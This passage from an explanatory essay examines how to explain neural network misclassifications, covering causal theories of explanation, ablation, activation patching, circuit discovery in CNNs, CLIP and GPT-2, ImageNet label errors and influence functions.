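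A network can behave the same way. Suppose that in a variant of D the spots hold the floor activation down to zero. The margin is then 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the label is "leopard". When we remove the spots, the floor activation rises to 2.5, the margin becomes 0.6 and the label is still "leopard". The spots look harmless, and even seem to have helped the correct label. To find the real cause, we have to remove the spots while keeping the floor activation at its actual value of zero. The margin then falls to −1.4. Halpern's 2015 definition identifies Suzy as the cause in the same way, by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

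The floor pattern had no effect on this error, so the error was not overdetermined, unlike the one in the original D. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example with two linked pixels and note that current explanation tools for images ignore such links.

Every step in an explanation of an error can be correct even if the first cause has no overall effect on the outcome. Aaron Mueller uses the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she didn't survive because of the boulder. In a network, a leopard print might raise one activation that adds 1 to the margin and another that subtracts 1. The print affects the first activation, which affects the margin, but the print has no overall effect on the margin. Someone therefore has to test the whole chain from beginning to end, as well as each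 step.

### Is a full account too large to be an explanation?

An account that included every weight and every pixel would satisfy the requirements, but nobody could use it.

Some requirements make an explanation much larger. In a ResNet50 example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a set of pixels that was merely sufficient for the label had a confidence of 0.04, while the strictest kind of complete explanation needed 82 percent of the image. People can learn almost nothing about which part of an image mattered from an explanation that includes most of it.

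But an explanation can meet these requirements without including every detail. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes starting with all the causal influences on an event and removing whatever isn't needed for the event to follow. If a rock breaks a window, the exact path of each splinter is irrelevant to why the window broke. In C, we can drop the spots, because "leopard" follows without them. We can also replace the exact floor activation with a range, since any value above 2.125 gives "leopard" with these cushions, even without spots. The remaining explanation is that the floor pattern was strong and the cushion edges were too weak to outweigh it.

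In D, this procedure can remove either the spots or the floor pattern from the explanation, leaving the other. Either short explanation is correct about what was enough to cause the error, but someone who stops after finding one will not know about the other. It is therefore safer to test the factors together before removing detail.

Critics have similarly complained that Craver and other philosophers who study mechanisms think more detail always makes a better explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) replies that an explanation of how something works needs some detail about its parts, but not all of it. No explanation so far would count if it had to be complete. How much detail is enough depends on what people want to do with the explanation.

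A short explanation can still hide a gap. Craver warns about filler terms, which stand in for a process nobody has described. "The network picked up on the spots" contains one, because "picked up on" could refer to almost any computation between the photograph and the label. "The floor pattern added 2.0 to the margin" is just as short but much more specific. As the "wheel" filter in the goldfish photograph showed, it still needs evidence that the activation responds to floor patterns.

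Aaron Mueller describes the remaining difficulty as a trade-off. An account that includes only parts with a clear effect on the output may not show how the network built those parts from the image, but one that includes every local influence is too long to understand. Length is a practical reason to leave things out, but a shorter explanation must still be true. For example, a three-word explanation of C in terms of the spots is wrong, even though it is shorter than the correct one.

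### Does the right level of detail depend on the question?

A person could object that an error has no single correct explanation, because different people need different answers. Someone choosing photographs for a furniture catalogue may only need to know that patterned floors cause errors, while an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know which activations respond to the floor.

An explanation can be correct without describing a mechanism. Saying that someone heated the gas inside a balloon explains why it expanded, even without mentioning molecules. Similarly, "C would have labelled the sofa correctly on a plain floor" can be a correct causal explanation of the error without describing the inside of the network, if replacing the floor in the image changes nothing else that affects the label.

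Philosophers disagree about whether a more detailed explanation is always better. Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that extra detail never harms an explanation, and that the lower-level parts are what actually cause the outcome. His example was smoking, which causes lung cancer through many different chemicals. But "smoking" is often the more useful answer, because it accounts for most cases and each chemical accounts for only some. Similarly, if a network makes the same error with rugs, tiles and carpets, each through different activations, "patterned floors" may be a better explanation than a list of units.

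Woodward argued that we can ignore fine details when they make no further difference once we know the broader factor. This gives us a test for whether a description is too coarse. Suppose we put several prints on the sofa that people judge equally spotted, keeping the colours and everything else the same. If they all give nearly the same margin, "spots" is probably a good enough description for this error. If one gives a margin of 0.7 and another gives −0.9, the network is responding to differences between the prints that the word "spots" does not capture, and the explanation needs more detail.

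The question people ask can therefore determine the contrast and the amount of detail, but not which factors made the difference. For network C, the catalogue editor and the engineer need different explanations, but both must mention the floor.

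## Can a single error be traced through the network?

Changing the fabric on the sofa can show whether the error depended on the print, but not what happened between the pixels and the logits. To find that out, researchers change activations partway through the computation and record how the output changes. They can read and alter every activation and repeat the run as often as they like, but deciding which activations to change and working out what they represent is much harder.

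### Ablation

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average. The result can depend on the value chosen. In network C from the previous section, setting the floor activation to zero lowers the margin of "leopard" over "sofa" from 0.7 to −1.3 and corrects the label. But suppose the floor activation averages 2.0 over many photographs of sofas. Replacing the actual value of 2.5 with this average lowers the margin only to 0.3, so the label stays "leopard".

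Both results are right, but they concern different cases. In the first, the network detected no floor pattern. The second shows that even a floor pattern of ordinary strength would have been enough to cause the error.

Setting a unit to zero can also be misleading if the unit is almost never inactive on real photographs. The later layers then receive a combination of activations they never received in training, and the output may change because that combination is unusual. Researchers therefore sometimes replace the unit's activation with its activation for another input (resample ablation), or with a constant optimized to disturb the output as little as possible (optimal ablation).

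### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. It works best with two inputs that differ only in the suspected cause, such as the sofa with its leopard print and the same sofa in grey fabric. A researcher would do the following:

1. Run the network on the grey sofa and store its activations.
2. Run it on the leopard-print sofa, but replace one activation, or one whole map of activations, with the stored version.
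3. Let the later layers continue from there and record the margin.

For network A from the first section, the margin was 3 with the print and −2 with grey fabric. Suppose that copying one map from the grey run into the leopard-print run lowers the margin to 0.5. We can then calculate how much of the print's effect the replacement removed:

share removed = (margin with the print − margin after patching) / (margin with the print − margin with grey fabric)

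This gives 2.5 / 5, or 50 percent. The researcher can also copy in the other direction, from the leopard-print run into the grey one, to see whether that map alone is enough to bring back the error. If the margin rises only from −2 to −0.5, the map alone is not enough. The two directions roughly test the two conditions in Halpern's definition of explanation, dependence and sufficiency.

Patching can trace only what differs between the two runs. A map that responds only to the wall behind the sofa has the same values in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, even if the wall adds 2 to the margin. To measure the wall's contribution, the researcher would need another pair of photographs in which the walls differ.

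### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections proposed to produce a given behaviour. To test it, researchers run the network with everything outside the circuit ablated or patched. If the output stays nearly the same, they call the circuit faithful, in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg's.

The best-known early circuits came from InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described how units in one layer of the network combine units from the layer before. For example, a car detector had positive weights for windows in the upper part of its field and for wheels in the lower part. This showed how a network could build an object from parts, which is close to the old shape hypothesis. The paper did not explain why the network misclassified any particular photograph.

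Later methods find circuits automatically. A typical program removes one connection at a time, checks how much the output changes, and leaves the connection out if the change is small. The remaining connections form the circuit. The result depends on the inputs and on how the program measures change, so a circuit found using correctly labelled photographs may not contain whatever causes the errors.

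### An astronaut labelled as a shovel

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) explained in *CRAFT* why ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A normal heat map highlighted part of the picture but did not show what the network had detected there. Thomas Serre, one of the researchers, said in Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* that the highlighted region was in the middle of the picture and shaped like a shovel.

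CRAFT is meant to add what the network detected. It looks for "concepts", which are patterns of activation that recur across many pictures:

1. It collects pictures that the network labels "shovel", whether or not the label is correct.
2. It cuts pieces out of them, runs each piece through the network up to a chosen layer, and stores the activations.
3. It searches for a small set of patterns that can approximate the activations of every piece when added together in different amounts.
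4. It shows the pieces that contain the most of each pattern, so that a person can name it.

The search in step 3 uses non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method in which neither the patterns nor the amounts can be negative. For each piece,

activations ≈ (amount 1 × pattern 1) + (amount 2 × pattern 2) + …

For instance, a piece showing a shovel stuck in the ground might be 0.9 of one pattern and 0.4 of another. Since nothing can be subtracted, the patterns tend to correspond to separate parts. Fel and colleagues chose the method partly because earlier work had found that it produces understandable concepts. If a concept is still unclear, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of pieces that contain the most of it and repeats the search in an earlier layer, which can split the concept into simpler ones.

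Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones the network uses. They therefore rank them with total Sobol indices, which come from the study of complex simulations. The program varies the amounts of all the concepts at random, runs the remaining layers and calculates

importance of a concept = average variance in the output when only that concept varies / total variance in the output when all of them vary

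The measure averages over many settings of the other concepts, so it can detect a concept that matters only when another is weak, which removing one concept at a time can miss. The ranking is therefore based on interventions inside the network. In Serre's example of the tench, the fish's torso had about 60 percent of the total weight. Another concept was the face of a white man, because so many photographs of tench show an angler holding one.

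For the astronaut, the researchers called the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggested that dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and that people often wear ski pants when they clear snow. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers.

The ranking supports the claim that these activation patterns affect the shovel logit. People named the patterns by looking at pictures, as they did with the "wheel" filter in the goldfish photograph. The "ski pants" pattern might respond to any thick, pale trousers, or to a pair of legs with a certain outline. The story about clearing snow explains why such a pattern would go with shovels, but the published figure shows no test in which removing the pattern from the astronaut's activations changed the label.

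The method also limits the possible explanations. If the patterns come from pictures labelled "shovel", the program has to describe the astronaut as a mixture of those patterns. It would describe the trousers using the closest available pattern, even if the match were poor. It would be useful to measure how much of the astronaut's activations the mixture fails to reproduce.

This error is also difficult to explain because the standard list of 1,000 classes has no "astronaut". The network could not have given the right answer, so there is no margin between "shovel" and a correct label. An explanation could still compare "shovel" with the label that came second. Someone could set the amount of "ski pants" to zero, then the amount of "dirt", then both, and see which change makes "shovel" lose its lead.

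In a test based on the one by Colin and colleagues, people who saw CRAFT's explanations became better at predicting classifiers' answers in two of three tasks. This is good evidence that the concepts are useful in general, but it doesn't confirm the account of the astronaut.

### A tiger cat labelled as a boxer

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, tried to trace an error through several layers of ResNet50, which had labelled a photograph of a tiger cat "boxer", a breed of dog. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who criticised the conflict pictures.)

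Their method describes the activations at each position in a layer as a mixture of concepts, as CRAFT does, but it finds the concepts by sorting activations from 50,000 images into groups and taking the centre of each group. It then draws a graph in which lines connect concepts in one layer to concepts in the next. The strength of a line is an estimate of how much the earlier concept contributed to the later one:

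contribution = amount of the earlier concept × average gradient as all the amounts rise together from zero to their actual values

The average makes this more reliable than a single gradient, but it is still an estimate.

The graph for the cat has two main routes. One starts in the lower half of the photograph, with concepts that the researchers named "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs", and leads to the label "tiger cat". The other starts in the upper half and leads through "boxer dog" concepts to the label "boxer". Kim, Han and Kwak concluded that the network had failed to resolve the conflict between the two routes.

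This account improves on "the cat looked like a boxer" because it covers the evidence for the correct label as well as the wrong one. It suggests that the network detected the stripes but that something else outweighed them.

However, the graph mostly illustrates the error rather than testing its cause. The researchers tested their line strengths on 100 other photographs by deleting concepts from one layer, starting with those that seemed most important. The targeted concept in a later layer weakened faster than it did under other rankings. They report no such deletion for the cat. A natural test would be to set the amount of the "boxer dog" concept to zero, run the remaining layers and see whether "tiger cat" then scores higher than "boxer".

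The graph may also leave out part of the cause. In the layers the researchers compared, the difference between the real activations and the mixture of concepts was 37 to 69 percent as large as the activations. Whatever this difference contributed to the error can't appear as a concept in the graph.

"Boxer dog" is also nearly a filler term, since a concept with that name will naturally lead to the label "boxer". We want to know what in the upper half of a photograph of a cat activated the concept. The published graph covers only the last three layers, so it does not show which simpler patterns were responsible.

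The same paper traces an adversarial image of a border collie that the network classified as a "sea slug". The final scores were 0.310 for "sea slug" and 0.00084 for "border collie". According to the graph, concepts for a wrinkled shape, a black and white ear and white fur combined into a "sea slug" concept, although none of them was wrong by itself. The researchers knew that a change to the pixels had caused the error, because they had made the change. They also had the original photograph, and the two images would make an ideal pair for activation patching.

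### Written words that mislead CLIP

The vision study with the strongest interventions concerns errors with a known cause. CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, can often be misled by a word written on a picture into labeling the picture with that word instead of the object. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits behind these errors in a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer.

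A transformer suits this kind of work because of how its parts communicate. Attention heads combine information from different patches of the image, while other parts, known as MLP blocks, process each patch separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, and later parts read from that total. Researchers can therefore change what one part sends to another and leave everything else it sends alone. When they test a circuit,

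input to a part = sum of original signals along connections in the circuit + sum of replacement signals along all other connections

For ordinary classes such as "zebra", the original signals come from a photograph containing the object, and the replacements come from a copy in which software has removed the object and filled in the background. For the written words, the original signals come from the picture with the word, and the replacements come from the same picture without it. The search then keeps the connections that carry the word's effect.

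Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 words. They calculated how the activations in each circuit differed, on average, between pictures with and without the word. This gave a direction for each part of the circuit, meaning a pattern of changes across its activations. They then weakened that pattern in new pictures:

new activation = old activation − strength × (amount of the pattern, if positive) × pattern

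The table shows results for three ways of placing the word on the picture. The attack success rate is how often the word misled the network.

| | Large text | Small text | Text in a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before (%) | 39.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Attack success after (%) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures before (%) | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures after (%) | 50.0 | 49.1 | 45.0 |
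| Accuracy on normal pictures before (%) | 57.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Accuracy on normal pictures after (%) | 55.8 | 55.7 | 49.9 |

Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so merely disturbing the network does not explain it. The intervention shows that the signal in these circuits was necessary for most of the errors. The intervention also improved accuracy on the attacked pictures, though not quite to the level for normal pictures. In some cases the network presumably no longer gave the written word as its label but still gave a wrong one.

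These are averages over many pictures, but the method could be applied to one picture by checking whether its label changed. The main limitation is that the researchers already knew the cause, because they had added the words themselves. The experiment shows that researchers can use circuits to locate the path of a known cause, but not that they can find an unknown one this way. It also doesn't explain how the network turned the shapes of the letters into a label.

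Circuits are also less definite than a drawing of one suggests. When the researchers searched for the same class with different samples of photographs, the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, where

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Two circuits with 100 connections each would have an overlap of about 0.67 if they shared 80. Żukowska and colleagues think the partial overlap reflects redundancy in the network, meaning that several partly different circuits can produce the same behaviour. If so, a circuit that is enough to produce an error may be only one of several, just as either the spots or the floor was enough in network D.

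Their circuits for ordinary classes tend to leave out connections that respond only to the background. The replacement pictures keep the original background, so these connections carry the same signal in both runs, and the search usually drops them. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to find the parts that recognise the object. But in network C the background caused the error. A circuit for "sofa" without the connections that respond to the floor would label our photograph correctly, so it could not explain why the whole network labelled it "leopard".

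### Do circuits repeat a model's mistakes?

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this problem occurs in practice. They took published circuits and methods for finding circuits, and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. A circuit got no credit for answering correctly when the model had made an error.

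All the models were language models. The most detailed results are for GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right continuation is "Sara", and only the two names counted as possible answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name for 884 of 100,000 sentences.

In 2023, other researchers manually found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. It is one of the most studied circuits in any model. The table compares it with circuits from three automatic methods. In the "average" columns, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. In the "other sentence" columns, they used activations from a similar sentence with three different names.

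| Circuit | Correct answers matched, average (%) | Errors matched, average (%) | Correct answers matched, other sentence (%) | Errors matched, other sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits match far fewer because they nearly always choose the right name. The circuit found by hand chooses the right name for about 99.4 percent of sentences when activations outside it are set to their averages, compared with 99.1 percent for the full model.

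Circuits are usually scored by an average, which doesn't show how many of the model's errors they miss. The circuit found by hand preserved about 96 percent of the model's average margin, relative to a version with everything ablated. But the model was wrong for fewer than 1 sentence in 100, so a circuit can miss nearly all the errors and still score very well.

The automatic methods had few errors to work with, but that is at most part of the reason they missed them. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search for a circuit, the resulting circuit matched 37.0 percent of errors, up from 9.3 percent, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. On a set of science questions that the model Gemma got wrong 38 percent of the time, one circuit still matched 80.3 percent of correct answers and only 54.4 percent of errors.

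### What the circuit had left out

Zhang and colleagues then used a program to search for the missing parts. It started from the circuit found by hand, tried adding attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, and kept additions that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers, ending with 63. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that GPT-2 small got wrong.

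| | Errors matched (%) | Correct answers matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 14.2 | 99.3 |
| Original circuit with a bias towards the wrong name | 20.4 | 98.9 |
| Original circuit with 63 additions | 75.1 | 98.9 |

Any change that makes the circuit choose the wrong name more often will match some extra errors by chance. To control for this, the researchers added a constant bias to the logit of the wrong name in every sentence, set so that the circuit lost as many correct answers as the larger circuit had. The bias matched only 20.4 percent of errors, and random additions of a similar kind matched between 17 and 41 percent. The 63 additions must have contained information about which sentences the model would get wrong.

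The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and the researchers traced them to two computations that the original omitted. Both involve how an attention head selects a word to copy from. The head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" for each earlier word, and it copies most from the words whose keys best match the query.

In the original account, some heads copy a name into the answer. Other heads detect which name has occurred twice and change the queries so that the copying heads avoid it. In the example above, this steers them away from "Courtney" and towards "Sara".

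One omitted computation interferes with this steering. The added heads bring in information from the object of the sentence, "bone", and this information changes the output of the steering heads. The queries then match "Courtney" better, and the copying heads copy the wrong name. To test this, Zhang and colleagues patched only the changed steering signal from the larger circuit into the original circuit's queries. The original circuit then gave the model's wrong answer for 120 of the 137 sentences.

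The researchers also tested the object's role directly. They made a copy of each sentence with the object replaced by "snack", and took from it only the information that the added heads would have copied from that position. The rest of the circuit ran on the original sentence, with "bone" still in place. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the test with the steering signal held at its previous value, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. This suggests that much, though not all, of the object's influence passed through the steering heads.

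The other omitted computation affects the keys. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, so the copying heads retrieve it less. Some heads that lower the score of whatever name they retrieve also retrieve the correct name more. In one sentence, this led the model to predict "Vanessa" instead of "Katie". Patching the changed keys for the correct name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys for the wrong name reproduced none.

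Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, and there are only 137 errors, at least 18 errors must be in both groups. For those sentences, either change alone was enough to make the original circuit give the wrong name. This looks like overdetermination, although in the full model both changes act together and other parts may alter their effects.

Few people reading the sentence about Sara and Courtney would guess that "bone" had anything to do with the error. They would more likely say that the model chose "Courtney" because the name occurs twice and is closer to the end, which is the language equivalent of a shared-feature explanation. Both facts are true, but they are also true of many sentences that the model completes correctly. The researchers' findings help explain why it failed on sentences like this one.

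Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of an object word produces the effect. They intervened only on attention heads and left the rest of the model running, so the larger circuit is not a complete path from the words to the answer. It still missed a quarter of the errors.

### How much of the gap is real?

Models often make errors by a small margin, so a circuit that describes a model quite accurately can still fail to reproduce its errors. Suppose that a model scores the wrong name 0.1 above the correct one, and a circuit reproduces every margin to within 0.3. The circuit may well score the correct name higher. The same inaccuracy would not change a correct answer with a margin of 4.

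Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had nearly the same margin. In some settings, this removed the gap in agreement. For one circuit in the model Llama, agreement was 54.9 percent on errors and 80.0 percent on all correct answers. On correct answers with margins like those of the errors, it was only 46.7 percent, so the circuit was poor at close decisions in general, not just at errors.

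The circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small, with activations outside it set to their averages, matched the full model on 94.9 percent of correct answers whose margins were comparable to those of the errors. It matched only 14.8 percent of the errors, so small margins do not explain the difference.

The match rate also depends on the choice of ablation, so a single figure reflects both the ablation and the circuit. The circuit found by hand matched 15.2 percent of errors with average activations, 40.6 percent with activations from another sentence, and 10.0 percent with learned constants (see the table of circuits). The larger circuit still improved on the original with activations from another sentence, but the rise was smaller, from 40.9 to 60.9 percent of errors.

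On a different task, completing the documentation of short computer programs, one automatic method found a circuit that reproduced errors about as often as correct answers. With average activations, the circuit matched 69.4 percent of errors and 65.6 percent of correct answers, so it wasn't especially accurate at either.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a circuit must reproduce an error to explain it, but reproducing it is not enough. In a further experiment on the model Qwen, they added a separate constant to the logit of each possible answer. This raised a circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 38.5 to 62.8 percent, even though the constants describe nothing that happens inside the model. In network C, we could likewise delete the floor pattern and add 2.0 to the constant. The margin for our photograph would still be 0.7, but the explanation would be wrong.

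### Would circuits in a CNN do better?

Nobody appears to have run this test on a CNN. The closest evidence comes from *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which searches ResNet-101 and other models for circuits that stay the same when the set of photographs used to find them changes slightly. The method repeats the search on many random subsets of the photographs and keeps only the units that it selects almost every time.

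For each of 100 classes, the researchers found a circuit, set all the units outside it to zero and measured the circuit's accuracy on photographs of that class. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the circuits were right 95 percent of the time and the full network 78 percent. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the circuits were right 94 percent of the time and the full network 7 percent.

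Anani and colleagues see this as a success, because the circuits leave out misleading cues. Their circuit for "digital watch", for example, dropped units that respond to hands and wrists. But by the same figures, the circuits could have reproduced only a minority of the network's errors. On ImageNet-A, the full network was wrong about 93 photographs in every 100, and the circuits were wrong about only 6. Even if the circuits gave all 6 the same wrong labels as the network did, they would have matched only about 6 percent of its errors. On ordinary photographs, they could have matched at most 5 errors in 22, or 23 percent.

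This comparison is harsher than the one by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers always used the circuit for the correct class, which in a sense supplied the answer in advance. A useless circuit that labeled every picture as its own class would score 100 percent on photographs of that class. The circuits also weren't meant to explain errors. Still, the result shows that a circuit can be stable, compact and highly accurate without containing what made the network fail.

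Researchers could run a test on the sofa with existing methods. CaffeNet's fifth convolutional layer produces 256 maps, so they could copy each map in turn from the grey-fabric run into the leopard-print run and record the margin of "jaguar" over "studio couch". To look for causes that can replace each other, they could also copy every pair of maps, which would take another 32,640 runs of the last few layers. They could then trace the maps that changed the margin back through the earlier layers in the same way.

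The circuit should still label the sofa "jaguar", by roughly the original margin, when averages replace the activations outside it. If it gave "studio couch", it would be missing the cause of the error. If it gave "leopard", it might contain the response to spots but not whatever led CaffeNet to prefer one big cat to another. The researcher should also run the circuit on other furniture, both mislabelled and correctly labelled by CaffeNet, to check that it doesn't favour "jaguar" regardless of the image.

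Such a trace would cover one photograph and leave most of the network unexplained. Some of the largest research groups have moved away from trying to explain the rest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

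Both teams work mainly on language models, and their change of plan doesn't show that a complete account is impossible or that they have lost interest in individual failures. One reason Lindsey gives for the change is a growing need to investigate particular incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often requires finding which factors in the situation drove a model's decision.

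## Does the explanation have to reach back to the labels and training data?

Before tracing an error through a network, someone has to decide that the network's label was wrong, usually by comparing it with a label that people gave the photograph. The human label may be mistaken or name only one of several objects in the picture. Even when the error is real, tracing it through the network doesn't explain how training produced the network's weights.

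### Errors that are not the network's

ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs for testing classifiers, with one label each. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed five crowd workers each photograph in this set that a network had supposedly misclassified, along with the network's label, and asked whether the label was relevant to the image. For ResNet-101, all five said yes for 39.76 percent of the supposed errors. If we count a label as correct when at least four of the five accept it, the network's error rate falls from 22.69 to 9.47 percent.

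Many of these pictures show more than one object from the list of classes. For example, a photograph labelled "airliner" also shows a wing, and "wing" is another class. ImageNet's makers had searched the web for each class and asked workers to confirm that the object was in the picture, but didn't require them to list what else it showed.

However, people's agreement with a label can be misleading. Stock and Cisse also asked workers about adversarial images. The workers accepted 22 percent of the network's labels when they saw the whole image and 31 percent when they saw only the regions LIME selected. The network's labels were the same in both cases, and some of the selected regions merely made a wrong label look reasonable, though Stock and Cisse count the increase as a benefit of explanations.

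In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) used a panel of five reviewers instead of crowd workers. The panel examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer had made on 20,000 validation photographs, to which earlier reviewers had already added extra correct labels. The panel accepted that one plain yellow car was a taxi after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis.

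The panel removed 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44 percent, because the network was right, the case was unclear or the original label was faulty. About 40 percent of the remaining 378 were "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knew the class definitions. In one of these, the network labeled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

The latest full audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators marked the noticeable objects in all 50,000 photographs, with suggestions from AI models. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 percent showed no object from any listed class.

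Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these annotations to check the errors of 66 classifiers.

| Photographs | Wrong original label (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 11.1 |
| Misclassified by one ResNet-50 | 28 |
| Misclassified by all 66 classifiers | 61 |

The figures are approximate, because this audit and an earlier one reached the same verdict on the original label for only 86 percent of the photographs. But the earlier audit's figure for the last row is even higher, at 69 percent. Most photographs on which every classifier was scored as wrong have faulty labels, so they are poor evidence for a theory about deceptive features.

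Wrong labels explain a smaller share of errors when the network is weak. CaffeNet misclassifies about 43 percent of photographs, so if 11.1 percent have wrong labels, those labels can account for at most about a quarter of its errors. A wrong label doesn't explain the error on the sofa, since "jaguar" is wrong whatever the correct label is.

### Explaining a mistake the network did not make

One ImageNet photograph shows a sidewinder but has the label "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two species look almost identical to non-experts, so people, rather than the network, probably confused them. Suppose that a network labels the photograph "sidewinder" and this is counted as an error. A person could explain the supposed error by pointing out that both snakes have horns above their eyes and sandy scales. That is true, and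 the network may even have used those features, but its answer is correct.

The margin wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit is 9 for "sidewinder" and 7 for "horned viper", and that hiding the horns lowers the margin from 2 to −1. This would correctly show that the network's answer depended on the horns, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the horns had misled the network.

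Software can produce such stories too. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019; a different Guo) describes a program that explains bird classifications in sentences of the form "This is a … because it has …", filling the last gap with features such as "yellow breast" and "grey head" based on which filters were active. The researchers suggest using it to investigate errors, but they also report that about 4 percent of the labels in their bird dataset are wrong. The program would write the same kind of sentence for a mislabelled bird as for a real error.

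### What happened now, and what happened in training

When the label is right and the network is wrong, we can ask what in the network produced the output, or why training left the network that way. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, make this distinction and note that earlier methods mostly addressed the first question. An answer to the first question can be complete without mentioning any training photographs, because the network doesn't use them when it classifies a new one.

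Some ImageNet errors have an unusually clear cause in the training data. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation photographs also appear in the training set as exact copies, always with a different label. ResNet-50 gave the validation label for only 26.9 percent of them. When the researchers removed the copies from the training set and retrained the network, that share rose to 40.2 percent, while accuracy on the whole validation set stayed at 76.0 percent.

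The copies therefore seem to account for about 100 of the network's errors. The network gave the "wrong" label because it had learned that label for the same picture during training. Many of these photographs show one of two similar dog breeds, so it would be easy to find features they share. It is also doubtful whether many of these were errors, since about two thirds of the training labels that the researchers could check were acceptable too.

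Most misclassified images have no exact copy in the training data, but researchers can look for similar training photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for a hammer that their network had labelled "shovel". All ten of the most similar training photographs showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. This suggests that the shovel photographs may have contributed to the error, but the explanation still rests on shared features, because nobody removed those photographs and retrained the network.

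The training photographs that most influence a prediction don't always resemble the picture being classified. Koh and Liang estimated which training photographs had most helped a network recognise a particular fish, and some of them showed dogs.

### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether a training photograph mattered is to remove it and train the network again. Repeating this for each of more than a million photographs is impractical, so Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining.

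Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test picture would change if one training picture counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the test picture's loss) × (inverse of the Hessian) × (gradient of the training picture's loss)

- The gradient of the training picture's loss describes how that loss responds to a small change in each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is why there is a minus sign.
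- The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Using its inverse makes the influence larger where the other training pictures put up little resistance.
- The gradient of the test picture's loss converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the loss on the test picture.

Suppose a network has one weight, the loss gradient is 2 for the test picture and −3 for the training picture, and the Hessian is 4. The influence is −(2 × −3) / 4 = 1.5, so giving the training picture more weight would raise the loss on the test picture. Removing it from a training set of 100 pictures would lower that loss by about 1.5 / 100, or 0.015. If the Hessian were 0.5, the effect would be eight times as large. To explain a misclassification, a researcher can replace the test picture's loss with the margin.

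Koh and Liang tested the method on a fault they had created. They trained a simple model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital, but first removed most of the children who had not been readmitted. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model made many errors about children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

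They also showed that an error can have a cause in the training data that no one could find by looking at the photographs involved. They trained only the last layer of a network to distinguish dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs. For 57 percent of the test photographs that the network had classified correctly, they could reverse the label by changing a single training photograph, too slightly for anyone to see, and retraining.

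### When a single training photograph makes a difference

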